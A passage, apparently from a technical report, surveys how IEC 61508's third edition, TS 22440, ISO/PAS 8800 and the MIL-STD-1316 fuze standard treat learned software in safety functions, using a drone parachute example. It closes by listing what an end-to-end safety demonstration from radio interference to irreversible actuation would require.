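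The third edition of IEC 61508 will define more clearly which software it covers. Its draft scope, published in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, divides software into three technology classes. The standard applies on its own to class I, while developers of class II software must also meet a new specification, TS 22440. Class III algorithms are outside the scope, although the hardware that runs them can still have a safety integrity level, a grade for how dependably a safety function must work. The drone's processor could therefore receive such a level without any evidence that the network calculates g sensibly.

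The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the new first part closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, TS 22440 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools used in design. The first two apply to the drone because its interlocks guard against the network, and the network performs a safety function when it fires the parachute in a real fall. The specification's examples of application are still a draft, and an ISO/IEC comment period on them closed on 11 April 2026.

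ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI to the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262. According to Hess and colleagues, these include logic that supervises the AI and limits its behaviour, possibly with a conventional backup. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes such a design, in which a simpler, verified monitor checks an AI component that is hard to verify and switches the car to a safe state when it detects a failure. Car makers grade safety functions from A to D, with D the most demanding. In the proposal, the AI performs a grade D function, while the monitor may need only grade B. The AI or the safe-state mechanism must make up the difference, so the proposal may still rely on some credit for the AI. Unlike the car, the drone has no safe state to switch to in the air.

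Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026) report in *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, a US Army presentation dated 4 August, that work has started on revision G of the fuze standard MIL-STD-1316, last revised in 2017. They list AI and machine learning among the technologies affecting the fuze standards, along with hypersonic weapons, new logic devices and uncrewed munitions, but give no requirements for learned functions. A joint procedure for fault tree analysis is also in progress. Reviewers may have less time to apply it, because a 2025 Pentagon memo gives weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones.

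### Towards an end-to-end demonstration

A complete demonstration would include measurements of the errors that a real radio field causes in a sensor, a proof that a learned controller tolerates those errors over time, and evidence of a margin on the actuator's circuit. It would then combine these results in fault trees for both false and missed actuations.

Published work supplies parts of this chain. Zhang and colleagues exposed cameras to real interference but went no further than detecting it. Lin and colleagues' proof for a taxiing aircraft covers a whole control loop, but its sensor errors come from simulated images. Hess and colleagues' survey connects safety filters to the standards, but they assume that the controller knows the machine's state exactly, which excludes sensor noise. The learned predictor on the EAST tokamak triggered a real irreversible action, but that work includes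 no proof.

None of these four works covers the whole path of interference from a radio field to an irreversible action. A team building on them would still have to show that the error measured in one step is the error assumed in the next.
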